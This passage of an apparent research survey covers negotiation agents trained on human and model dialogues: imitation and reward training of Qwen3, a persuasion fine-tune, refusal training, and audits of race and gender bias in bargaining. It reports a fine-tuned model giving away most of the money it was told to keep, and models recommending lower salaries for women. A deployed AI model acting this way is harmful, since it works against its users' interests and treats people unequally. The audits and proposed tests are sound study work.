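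The paper calls these negotiations "filtered", but its description of the data preparation doesn't give a rule for discarding any. Filtering can itself affect what the student learns. If the researchers had kept only negotiations that ended well for one side, the student would have learned from examples in which R1 was unusually successful.

The students were two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. After the imitation stage, each practised against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that stayed fixed, as buyer or seller at random. It negotiated eight times over the same item with the same limits, and the training program made its moves more likely in the negotiations that scored above the average of the eight. The score was

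R = 0.5 × valid commands + 0.5 × commands that ran + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Each of the four parts lies between 0 and 1, so the maximum is 2.5. The consistency part falls from 1 to 0.5 if the agent accepts an offer worse than one it rejected earlier or makes an offer worse than one the other side already rejected, and to 0 if it does both. The surplus share is 0 if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a deal at a loss.

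### Firmer after imitation, softer after reward

The researchers tested the models before training, after imitation, and after reward training. The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 in 400 scenarios where a profitable deal was possible. The last column is the product of the two before it, so a failed negotiation counts as a share of 0.

| Model and role | Deal rate | Surplus share in agreed deals | Surplus share in all negotiations (calculated) |
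|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

(The paper's text gives the untrained 8B buyer a deal rate of 53.5%, but the gain it reports for that buyer fits the 70% in its results table.)

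In agreed deals, imitation multiplied the surplus share by between 1.5 and nearly 2. The deal rate fell in three of the four rows. The exception is the 8B buyer, which was the weakest negotiator at the start and may have learned from R1 how to negotiate at all. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, another OpenAI model, which the students had not been trained against.

Imitation helped three of the four agents overall, because they gained more from better prices than they lost from failed negotiations. The exception was the 14B seller. It captured a much larger share in the deals it closed, but it closed fewer than half of its negotiations, so its share over all negotiations fell from 38% to 29%.

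The size of the gains fits the idea that the students copied R1's prices. When R1 bargains with itself, the buyer's and seller's shares of each agreed deal add up to 100%, so its average share across the two roles is 50%. After imitation, the 8B model's average share rose from 27% to 51% (41% as a buyer and 61% as a seller), and the 14B model's rose from 31% to 51%. The paper doesn't report how R1 itself would do against GPT-4.1, so this evidence is only suggestive.

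Imitation training also helped buyers most where they had been weakest. The researchers sorted the scenarios into five groups by the buyer's reservation price. In the lowest group, the 8B buyer captured 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini before training and 31.5% after. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to scale its offers to an item's value instead of memorizing prices.

The untrained models probably needed R1's example because they did not follow the advice in their prompt. They had apparently received the same instructions to open aggressively and concede slowly, but still settled for a small share. In 2017, the people who supplied the examples had little money at stake, and the network that copied them had no other source of negotiating habits. Imitating them therefore made it a soft negotiator. Qwen3 was already an agreeable assistant, so copying a firmer negotiator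 made it firmer.

### Why did reward training undo the gains?

After reward training, nearly all the figures were within about two percentage points of their starting values. The researchers attribute this to the surplus part of the reward, which can rise above 0 with a deal but is always 0 when the agent walks away, so the agent learns to close deals.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2017 and 2018 agents also earned nothing or lost points when a negotiation failed, yet reward training made them more stubborn.

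The practice partner may explain part of the difference. The earlier agents practised against partners that conceded easily, while GPT-4.1 conceded less readily. When the 14B seller held out, it lost more through failed deals than it gained in price. Reward training raised the seller's overall share from 29% to 40%.

But in the other three rows of the table, firmness helped against GPT-4.1, and reward training still lowered the overall share. The 8B buyer's share fell from 35% to 14%. The surplus part of the reward is this same share, so an agent simply learning to maximize it would not have lowered it.

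The consistency check might have pushed the agents towards early acceptance, because an agent that accepts the first offer can never fail it. The seller of the used bicycle, for example, has a limit of $160, and the buyer will pay up to $220. If the seller accepts an offer of $180, it gets a third of the surplus and a total score of 1.83, assuming that all its commands work. If it rejects $180 and later accepts $175, it gets a quarter of the surplus but loses 0.25 for inconsistency, so its total is 1.5, which is no better than walking away.

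If a negotiation's text exceeded the length limit, the program ended it and gave it a total score of 0, whereas an orderly walk-away could score 1.5. This happened in about 3.2% of negotiations at first, and less often as the model learned to finish in fewer rounds. The researchers designed the training so that these cut-off negotiations would have almost no direct effect on the model. The paper doesn't report how each part of the reward changed during training, so we can't tell how much the consistency check or the length limit mattered.

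It is also puzzling that the final models resemble the untrained ones so closely, because the training objective penalized departures from the imitation-trained model and should have preserved some of R1's firmness. According to the paper, successful negotiations were rare early in reward training, and the model accepted losing deals more than 30% of the time, whereas the imitation-trained models had done so in at most 1.25% of test negotiations. Applying the same reward training directly to the untrained Qwen3 models would help clarify whether the imitation stage mattered. If they ended up behaving the same way, the reward would be enough to explain the result, and the imitation stage would have made no lasting difference.

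The researchers' criticism of the reward is more convincing when the buyer's limit is below the seller's. If the bicycle's buyer can pay at most $150 and the seller's limit is $160, the seller should walk away, but the surplus part of its score is 0 whether it walks away or sells at a loss. In such cases, the 8B seller sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% after reward training. Against o3-mini, it did so in 6.5% after reward training. The 14B seller hardly ever sold at a loss at any stage. The researchers propose an explicit penalty for such deals.

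A negotiator can sometimes get good prices and still close most deals. The same paper compared five larger models from 2025 without fine-tuning. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its reservation price and then conceded quickly. It captured 77% of the surplus in its deals and closed 95.6% of its negotiations, the best result on both measures. The Qwen3 sellers learned from R1's demonstrations to hold out for more, but apparently not when to concede.

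None of these tests involved people. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini can keep bargaining through ten rounds of firm counter-offers, but a human buyer might leave after three. Deal rates could therefore be lower with people, particularly for the imitation-trained sellers.

### A model trained to persuade

The outcome of a negotiation also depends on which role the model learned. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had fifteen language-model agents ask each other for money. The holder had $100 and was told to keep as much as it could, but it was allowed to donate if that seemed reasonable. The requester tried to raise money for a cause and could appeal to emotion or logic, but could not threaten or deceive. Each side had up to ten turns, and every agent played both roles against every other, for 1,049 games in all.

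The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands, while the requester's explained only 2%. Part of this gap came from three holders that gave away almost nothing and two that the researchers had trained themselves. Without those holders, the holder's identity explained 22% of the variation and the requester's explained 4%.

One of the two trained agents was Qwen3-8B, the smaller model from the bilateral-trade study. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned it on 8,000 dialogues on subjects such as charity, health and finance. The assistant is always the persuader in these dialogues, so it almost never has to decline a request. The table compares the model before and after this training, with the same prompts and opponents.

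| Qwen3-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its $100 given away | 12.4% | 83.5% |
| Games in which it kept more than half | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| Chance of giving something in its first reply | 14% | 71% |
| Average gift in its first reply | $4.71 | $29.78 |
| Share of the other side's $100 raised when asking | 9.1% | 19.8% |

The last row makes the training look more successful than it was. When the untrained model played the requester, technical failures ended 35 of its roughly 70 games on the first turn, and the researchers counted these as raising nothing. It must therefore have raised about 18% in the games that worked, only slightly less than the fine-tuned model's 19.8%. Training the model to persuade made it give away nearly seven times as much without making it much more persuasive.

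It is hard to say how much of this the model copied from people. The 8,000 dialogues contain about 1.9 million words. The researchers say the dialogues come from public persuasion corpora, but they don't name the corpora or say what share people wrote. If the set includes the charity dialogues that Wang and colleagues collected from crowd workers, those make up at most an eighth of it.

Sadab and colleagues also edited the text, removing hedging and the assistant's references to itself and adding a short empathetic opening to most of the persuader's messages. Even a dialogue that began as a human transcript would therefore no longer exactly match what a person had written.

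The researchers attribute the change to the lack of refusals in the training data. This is plausible, but they did not train a comparison model on data that included refusals, and the data could have caused the same behavior in other ways. A model that has learned to begin with sympathy may be less likely to follow with a "no", just as the 2017 agent's "I agree" led people to expect a deal. The training may also have weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, including the instruction to keep its money. The researchers also ran the two versions on different systems, although this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

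Human persuaders' own promises to donate could be another cause of the model's gifts. If the training set contains such promises, as Wang and colleagues' dialogues do, the model may have learned that pledges are normal in conversations about charity. The game deducts the pledged money only when the model is the holder. The transcripts of its games could show whether it phrased its gifts as pledges.

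The original corpora may well contain refusals, in the lines of the people being persuaded. A model trained on both sides of each dialogue, as the 2017 negotiator was, would also practise the role of the person who can decline. This would test the researchers' explanation without requiring new dialogues. It would also teach the model to give in as often as those people did, so at best it might hold its position only as firmly as an average crowd worker.

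The usual safety tests would probably miss the change, because they check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a request for a donation isn't harmful. Sadab and colleagues suggest putting an agent in the holder's role, sending it about twenty opening requests and counting its refusals. Across the fifteen agents, those that refused more often on the first turn tended to lose less overall (rank correlation −0.73). Some agents rarely refused but still lost little because their first gifts were small.

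### Training on refusals

The same researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, almost entirely on refusals. They trained it to imitate 842 holder turns by two xAI models, Grok-4 and Grok-4.1-Fast, from games in which the requester got nothing. Qwen3-4B gave away 94.8% of its money before training and 1.0% afterwards.

They also trained a requester on 595 turns that two DeepSeek models produced in games where they raised money. It raised 68.0% from two holders it hadn't encountered in training, compared with 43.6% before training. In an earlier run, half the size and with one different holder, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. The next table shows the results when the untrained and trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model played each other.

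| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

This worked so well partly because the researchers discarded every game that had gone badly for the player they wanted to copy. Their filter was similar to the one in the Diplomacy study that kept only the turns of players who gained ground, except that they selected on the result of the whole game.

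The requester's training also shows that imitation loss is only loosely related to success. Over three passes through the data, the loss on held-out examples rose from 1.17 to 1.30, so the model became worse at predicting what the DeepSeek models would write, but it got better at raising money. The usual practice of keeping the version with the lowest held-out loss would have selected a weaker fundraiser.

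Refusing is easy to teach in this game because the holder gains nothing by giving, so a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. A buyer that refused every offer would never buy anything. The 14B seller had a milder form of this problem after imitation training and failed to close more than half of its profitable deals.

Both halves of the experiment are small. Sadab and colleagues tested the trained holder against only two requesters, the untrained and trained versions of the same small model. They have not yet tested it against a person with a good reason for asking.

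### Rewarding replies that resemble the demonstrations

Further training after imitation doesn't always aim at better deals. In *PRISMA*, Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to respond to the other side's emotions when negotiating in job interviews or dividing camping supplies. The second stage of training still teaches the agent to imitate, because it rewards replies that resemble those in the training data.

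ChatGPT wrote nearly all of that data. The researchers first had it summarize the situations in two earlier negotiation corpora, including the campsite dialogues that Chawla and colleagues had collected from people. ChatGPT then invented more situations, for a total of 840 job interviews and 1,648 campsite negotiations, and wrote a new dialogue for each. Human annotators wrote ten sample dialogues for each setting, and the researchers gave ChatGPT a few of these as examples. The situations therefore come partly from human negotiations, but ChatGPT produced most of the offers, concessions and wording.

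Three annotators rated every ChatGPT-generated dialogue from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 3 on all of them. One quality was fairness, defined as a balanced outcome that benefits both sides, so an agent trained on the remaining dialogues would seldom see a negotiator accept a bad deal or profit from an uneven one. Average ratings for naturalness, or how closely the dialogue resembled human negotiation, were about 4.8. These ratings show that the text reads well, but they don't measure whether the negotiators concede as early, plead as often or walk away as readily as people do.

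Before each reply, the agent writes a rationale in which it names the other person's emotion and its likely cause, considers how the person might see things differently, and picks one of twelve strategies, such as active listening or positive framing. In the first stage, Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, learned to produce both the rationale and the reply by likelihood training.

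The second stage uses direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each situation, the model writes several rationales with replies. A program compares each reply with the one ChatGPT wrote, by turning both into vectors and measuring the angle between them. If the two are similar enough, the rationale counts as preferred (r⁺), and if they are different enough, it counts as rejected (r⁻). Training then lowers the loss

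L = − log σ(β [log(p_new(r⁺) / p_old(r⁺)) − log(p_new(r⁻) / p_old(r⁻))])

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model assigns before and after the update, and β controls how strongly the new model is kept close to the old one. An unchanged model has a loss of 0.69. If the update doubles the probability of the preferred rationale and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in square brackets is log 4, about 1.39. If β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

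The researchers then had the improved model write rationales for more dialogues, kept the rationales that led to replies like ChatGPT's, and retrained the original Llama model on the enlarged set. They repeated these steps several times.

This loss does not measure the value of a deal. If ChatGPT, playing an employer, offered a salary of $90,000 and the model, in the same role, offered $95,000 in almost the same words, the program would probably treat the two replies as equivalent, and the extra $5,000 a year would not count against the model.

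Kajare and colleagues compared their agent with others trained on the same kind of data. The table gives the results for job interviews, with human ratings from 1 to 5 in the last two columns.

| Training | Perplexity | Bargaining efficacy | Fairness of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 6.98 | 3.30 | 3.28 |
| Likelihood, with emotion information | 6.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 6.49 | 4.18 | 4.12 |
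| PRISMA | 5.20 | 4.36 | 4.30 |

PRISMA did best on every measure, and the agents ranked in the same order in campsite negotiations. But an agent that had only likelihood training with emotion information achieved 0.65 points of PRISMA's 1.06-point gain in bargaining efficacy over plain likelihood training. PRISMA scored 0.18 points higher than the agent trained with human feedback. Raters judged how well the agents bargained, and their scores may differ from what the agents would have earned.

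The low perplexity is unsurprising, because the agent was trained repeatedly to match ChatGPT's replies. A prompted GPT-5, though far more capable, scored below a fine-tuned Llama-2 on other measures of resemblance to the test dialogues because it had not been fine-tuned to match ChatGPT's style.

### Human and synthetic demonstrations compared

Neither PRISMA nor the bilateral-trade study trained the same model on human negotiations, so their results can't show what the synthetic dialogues added or lost. Liao and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data in 2024 and found that GPT-3.5 scored lower against people after learning from dialogues by GPT-4, a stronger model, than after learning from human ones. Learning from R1, however, later helped most of the Qwen3 agents. One reason for the difference could be that Liao and colleagues tested their models with people, while the Qwen3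 agents faced only other models.

A researcher could test this more closely by fine-tuning one copy of Qwen3 on human conversations and another on DeepSeek-R1's, since the workers in He and colleagues' study and R1 haggled over items from the same collection of Craigslist advertisements. However, the human sellers had no reservation prices, and a program would have to convert their messages into formal offers. If both copies became firmer, almost any haggling examples might be enough to overcome an assistant's agreeableness, but if only the copy trained on R1's dialogues did, its firmness would have come from R1.

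## Unequal offers to different people

An agent trained on human negotiations may learn to bargain harder with some people than with others if the negotiators in its training data did. Researchers usually test for this with audits, which change one detail, such as a name, keep everything else the same and compare the results. Audits have found human sellers quoting different prices to Black and white buyers, and language models suggesting different salaries to women and men. None of these audits tested an agent trained on negotiation transcripts, so the main reason to think such agents discriminate is that they learn from human negotiations.

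### Car dealers and private sellers

Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, sent 38 testers to 153 dealerships in the Chicago area. Two testers, one of them always a white man, visited each dealership separately and bargained for the same model. All the testers were between 28 and 32, with similar education and clothes. They didn't know the study was about discrimination.

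The testers also followed a script. After the dealer's first offer, they waited five minutes and countered with an offer equal to the dealer's estimated cost for the car. At some dealerships they then split the difference between their last offer and the dealer's, a rule that He and colleagues later wrote into one of their haggling agents. At others, they raised each new offer by a fifth of the gap between their last offer and the sticker price. The visit ended when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to continue.

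| Tester | Dealer's profit on first offer | Dealer's profit on final offer | Final gap with white men | Share of first-offer profit conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | – | 45% |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 | $92 | 42% |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $411 | 27% |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 | 15% |

The price gaps were statistically significant for Black testers but not for white women, and the differences in concessions weren't significant. (The paper's summary table lists Black women's final gap as $246, but its own averages give $411.) In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received was better than the final offer his partner received after bargaining.

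Ayres and Siegelman could not determine the cause. Prejudice among owners or salespeople explained little, since Black testers did no better at minority-owned dealerships or with Black salesmen. The evidence fits somewhat better with dealers guessing how much each customer would pay. Dealers' first offer was the full sticker price for 29% of the testers who were not white men and 9% of the white men. In a separate survey, 61% of Black respondents and 31% of white ones believed that sticker prices were not negotiable. A dealer who relies on such averages will also overcharge Black customers who know that they can negotiate.

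The ranking of the groups is less certain than the existence of a gap. In an earlier Chicago test that Ayres (1995) describes, dealers asked Black women for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and Black men for more than twice. The later study had only five Black male testers, so one man's manner could have influenced the average. *Race effects on eBay* (2015) notes that such studies can't fully rule out differences in demeanour. It avoided the problem by showing buyers only a hand holding the card for sale, and cards in a dark-skinned hand sold for about 20% less.

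A newer experiment on Craigslist, the site that supplied He and colleagues' advertisements, found no such price gap. For *Race, Sexual Orientation, and Intersectionality in Distributive Negotiation Outcomes for Men*, Chang, Kirgios and Zlatev (2026) emailed 3,000 used-car sellers as fictitious buyers. The buyers had names that readers reliably took to be Black, East Asian or white, and each mentioned a wife or a husband. If a seller was willing to negotiate, the buyer offered 85% of the seller's price.

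Straight white men ended with an average price of 96.8% of the listing price, and straight Black and East Asian men with 97.0%. For Black buyers, the gap could be at most about 0.8% of the listing price within the margin of error, or $83 on a $10,000 car. These averages count sellers who never replied as offering no discount, which pulls the groups closer together. The exchange stopped after the seller's second reply, so the study provides little evidence about long negotiations with professional dealers. It also didn't include women.

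The replies did differ in politeness. On an automatic scale, replies to straight white men averaged 0.70, compared with 0.59 for straight Black men and 0.55 for straight East Asian men. (Gay white men received replies 50.9% of the time, compared with 58.5% for straight white men.) In a follow-up with 500 people, less polite replies made readers less inclined to negotiate in future. An agent trained on the text of such emails could learn to be curt with particular buyers while quoting everyone the same price, and an audit that compared only prices would not detect this.

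### Language models as advisers

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, ran an early audit of this kind on GPT-4 and five other models. They asked for advice on buying a bicycle, car or house from a named person, and on what starting salary to offer a named candidate. Other prompts covered chess matches, elections and sports drafts, bringing the total to 42. They combined each prompt with 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white women or men, and repeated every combination 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers.

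Overall, white men's names led to the most favourable answers and Black women's names to the least favourable. In the purchase prompts, the named person is the seller, so a less favourable answer is a lower suggested offer.

Salinas and colleagues also varied how much information they gave the model. A description of the item, such as a car's make and year, sometimes narrowed the gaps and sometimes widened them. Adding a number, such as an outside estimate of the car's value, removed the gaps in most scenarios. This remedy is less reassuring for salaries, where the number was the candidate's previous pay. If an earlier employer underpaid a woman because of her sex, a model that relies on her old salary will carry the difference into the new offer, even if her name has no effect.

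The direction of the bias varies between audits. Salinas and colleagues cite two studies, one of hiring and one of a wide range of decisions, in which language models favoured minorities. The choice of names can also affect an audit's result. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, one model gave the name Greg Baker a score of 7.67 and every other name between 7.73 and 7.83. Another white man's name scored within that range, so an audit that used only Greg Baker to represent white men could have reported a racial gap that came from one name.

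More recent models still give different salary advice to women and men. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) first ran 6,000 queries in which otherwise identical users stated their gender, age and occupation. The recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men on average. They then sent 80,000 queries to four models, signalling gender only by first names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap was $5,820, but because the models differed so much, Born and colleagues emphasise the consistent direction more than this figure.

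The models also suggested that women and men bargain for different things. When they ranked 25 terms of employment, they placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and help with relocation higher for men. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The models' gender differences closely followed these ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.71 (negative because the models ranked the most caregiver-like terms higher for women). A woman who follows this advice may never ask for stock options, in which case the salary gap understates her loss.

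Born and colleagues consider whether the models are correctly predicting what women and men want on average. They reply that the users had said nothing about their own wishes, so the models were applying a group average to individuals, as the car dealers may have done. Their audit tested no remedy and can't show where the differences came from. The models could have learned them from human text, but post-training, system prompts or the way a model samples its answers could also have contributed.

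### When the model does the bargaining

A request for advice gets a single answer, but differences in bargaining can build up over several turns. In Ayres and Siegelman's study, for example, car dealers' first offers were $318 higher for Black women than for white men, and their final offers were $411 higher. An audit of only an agent's opening offers would miss any part of a gap that comes from later concessions.

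*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) follows models through whole negotiations, varying the language (English or Korean), the buyer's persona and the seller's urgency. In 432 negotiations with Alibaba's Qwen, the rate of agreement was about 14 percentage points higher in Korean, although the margin of error extends down to zero. The difference developed as the two sides bargained and wasn't due to their opening offers.

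Agreed prices were also lower in Korean, by 0.188 "target spans". If a span is the distance between the two sides' targets, as the name suggests, a buyer and seller whose targets were $100 apart would settle about $19 lower in Korean. The 0.188 figure is reported without a margin of error and covers only negotiations that ended in a deal, and deals were not equally common in the two languages. A comparison with Google's Gemini showed a similar difference of 0.250.

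These results make it plausible that how a person speaks can change a model's bargaining even when the item and the targets stay the same. They don't show that dialect has this effect, because two dialects of English share most of their words, while switching from English to Korean changes every word the model reads and writes.

### From biased records to biased offers

A negotiating agent can treat people differently by race or gender even if its input has no field for either. If a buyer signs a message "Terrell", the context encoder processes the name along with the rest of the text. If sellers in the training dialogues replied differently to buyers with different names, the names help predict the replies, so likelihood training adjusts the encoder to retain information about them.

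Suppose 1,000 recorded buyers made the same offer for the same car, half with names typical of group A and half with names typical of group B. Each seller either came down to $10,000 or held out for $10,500. Sellers came down for 70% of the A buyers and 30% of the B buyers.

A model that ignores names does best by predicting a 50% chance that the seller lowers the price, which gives an average loss of 0.69. If its encoder separates the two sets of names, it can predict 70% for A buyers and 30% for B buyers, and the loss falls to 0.61. Training therefore pushes the model towards using the names. As a seller, it would then quote A buyers an average of $10,150 and B buyers $10,350, reproducing the $200 gap in the records.

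The agent can also discriminate more than the people it copied. If the program applies Lewis and colleagues' temperature of 0.5 to this choice as a whole, 70% becomes 84% and 30% becomes 16%, so the gap grows to about $345. An agent that always picks the more likely reply would charge every B buyer $500 more than every A buyer, although nearly a third of the recorded sellers offered B buyers the lower price.

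Deleting the names from the records wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose 80% of B buyers and 20% of A buyers use a certain phrase, and sellers responded only to the names. Without names, the model can still learn that sellers lowered their price for 38% of the buyers who used the phrase and 62% of those who didn't. Its average offers to the two groups would differ by $72. It would also quote a higher price to any A buyer who used the phrase. Dialect could have the same effect, and it is much harder to remove from a conversation than a name.

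A designer could instead add a copy of every record with the names swapped between the groups. Sellers would then appear to lower their prices for half of the buyers in each group, so using the names would no longer reduce the training loss. But the phrase would still be a clue unless the designer swapped it too.

Giving the model an outside estimate of value, which worked for Salinas and colleagues, might also fail here. Without a price, a general model may rely on associations with the name, and an estimate gives it a better basis for an offer. In the invented records, however, the name predicts the price even though every car is the same. Ayres and Siegelman's dealers likewise made unequal offers even though they knew what their cars had cost them. A model trained on such sales would have a reason to use the name even when it knew the car's value.

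Some agents are less able to learn the link. In He and colleagues' act-based agent, the network that sets the price receives only acts and prices, so a buyer's name can't reach it. But the generator compares the buyer's words with old messages, so the buyer's name or way of writing could still affect which sentence the agent sends and how polite it is.

Research on negotiating agents also uses "bias" and "fairness" in senses that have nothing to do with social groups. *AgreeMate* (2024), which tests haggling language models, calls an outcome biased when it favours the buyer or the seller. Singh (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Strategy*, trained a model to forecast the results of the item-dividing and campsite negotiations, with a "fairness" term in its loss:

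L_fairness = (predicted gap − recorded gap)²

The gap is the difference between the two players' scores, so if one player scored 9 and the other 3, the recorded gap is 6. A forecast of 6 points each adds 36 to this term, while a forecast of 9 and 3 adds nothing. This makes sense for a forecaster, which should describe unequal results accurately. An agent trained with the same term to propose deals would learn to reproduce recorded inequality, including any that came from discrimination.

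### What reward training could change

Reward training could remove a copied difference or create a new one, depending on how the practice partners behave. Suppose a seller in the invented example gains $500 from a sale at $10,000, which every buyer would accept, and $1,000 from a sale at $10,500. Holding out for the higher price earns more on average if more than half of the buyers would accept it. If only 40% of each group would accept it, the agent earns most by coming down to $10,000 for everyone, and the copied difference should disappear with enough training.

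If 60% of the B buyers and 40% of the A buyers would accept $10,500, the agent earns most by holding out for that price with every B buyer and lowering it for every A buyer. It would learn this even if the recorded sellers had treated the two groups alike. Ayres and Siegelman suspected dealers of this kind of profit-seeking discrimination. They add that such discrimination can be profitable even against a group that is poorer on average, if enough of its members will pay a high markup.

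When the partner is simulated, past discrimination might have caused the difference in acceptance. Recorded B buyers may have accepted higher prices because dealers had refused them anything better. A model that imitates those buyers will accept high prices too, and an agent trained against it will learn to overcharge B buyers. This is an inference from how the training works, and a test with real buyers could contradict it.

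### Would role-played transcripts carry this bias?

Most of the agents in this field learned from crowd workers who typed to a stranger, often about goods they didn't own. This is a strong reason to doubt that the results from car dealerships carry over. A worker can discriminate only if the chat reveals something about who the other person is and the worker responds to it. The short conversations in the item-dividing game contained few such clues, and because the item values were random, a player's needs were unrelated to their identity.

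Haggling and campsite dialogues contain more personal details. Workers mentioned husbands, wives and children, and their spelling or phrasing may have suggested a background. But many of these details were part of the role the worker was playing. A man playing a mother would add noise to any link between gender and price, although his partner might still respond to him as a mother. People can also make assumptions about someone they can't see, as the mostly masculine pronouns in the Diplomacy messages suggest.

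The older crowd-work corpora probably contain much less price discrimination than records of real sales would. An agent trained on real sales can learn how people bargain when their own money is at stake, but it may also learn how they treat different customers. Where a corpus records the players' gender or ethnicity, a researcher could test for such discrimination by comparing the deals that different groups got, after allowing for the values the program assigned to each player.

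Clean transcripts protect an agent only if it has no other source of bias. The 2017 network learned from a single small corpus. Such networks usually replace all rare words with one symbol, so it probably could not have treated two unfamiliar names differently. A pretrained language model has already learned associations from a vast amount of other text, perhaps including the kind of salary gaps that Born and colleagues measured. If the negotiation transcripts contain no names, the training loss does not directly penalize the model's associations with them. Fine-tuning might weaken these associations by accident or leave them unchanged.

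The audits of general models are therefore more relevant to recent agents than to the early ones, but they don't show how large any gap in those agents' offers would be. A model that recommends a lower salary to a woman may or may not offer her less when it plays the employer. A researcher could test this by having the same agent negotiate repeatedly over the same items with a partner who follows a fixed script, as Ayres and Siegelman's testers did, and changing only the partner's name or dialect. The test would need several names for each group, and it should record tone and failed negotiations as well as prices. Running it on the pretrained model, then after imitation and after reward training, would show at which stage any gap appeared.
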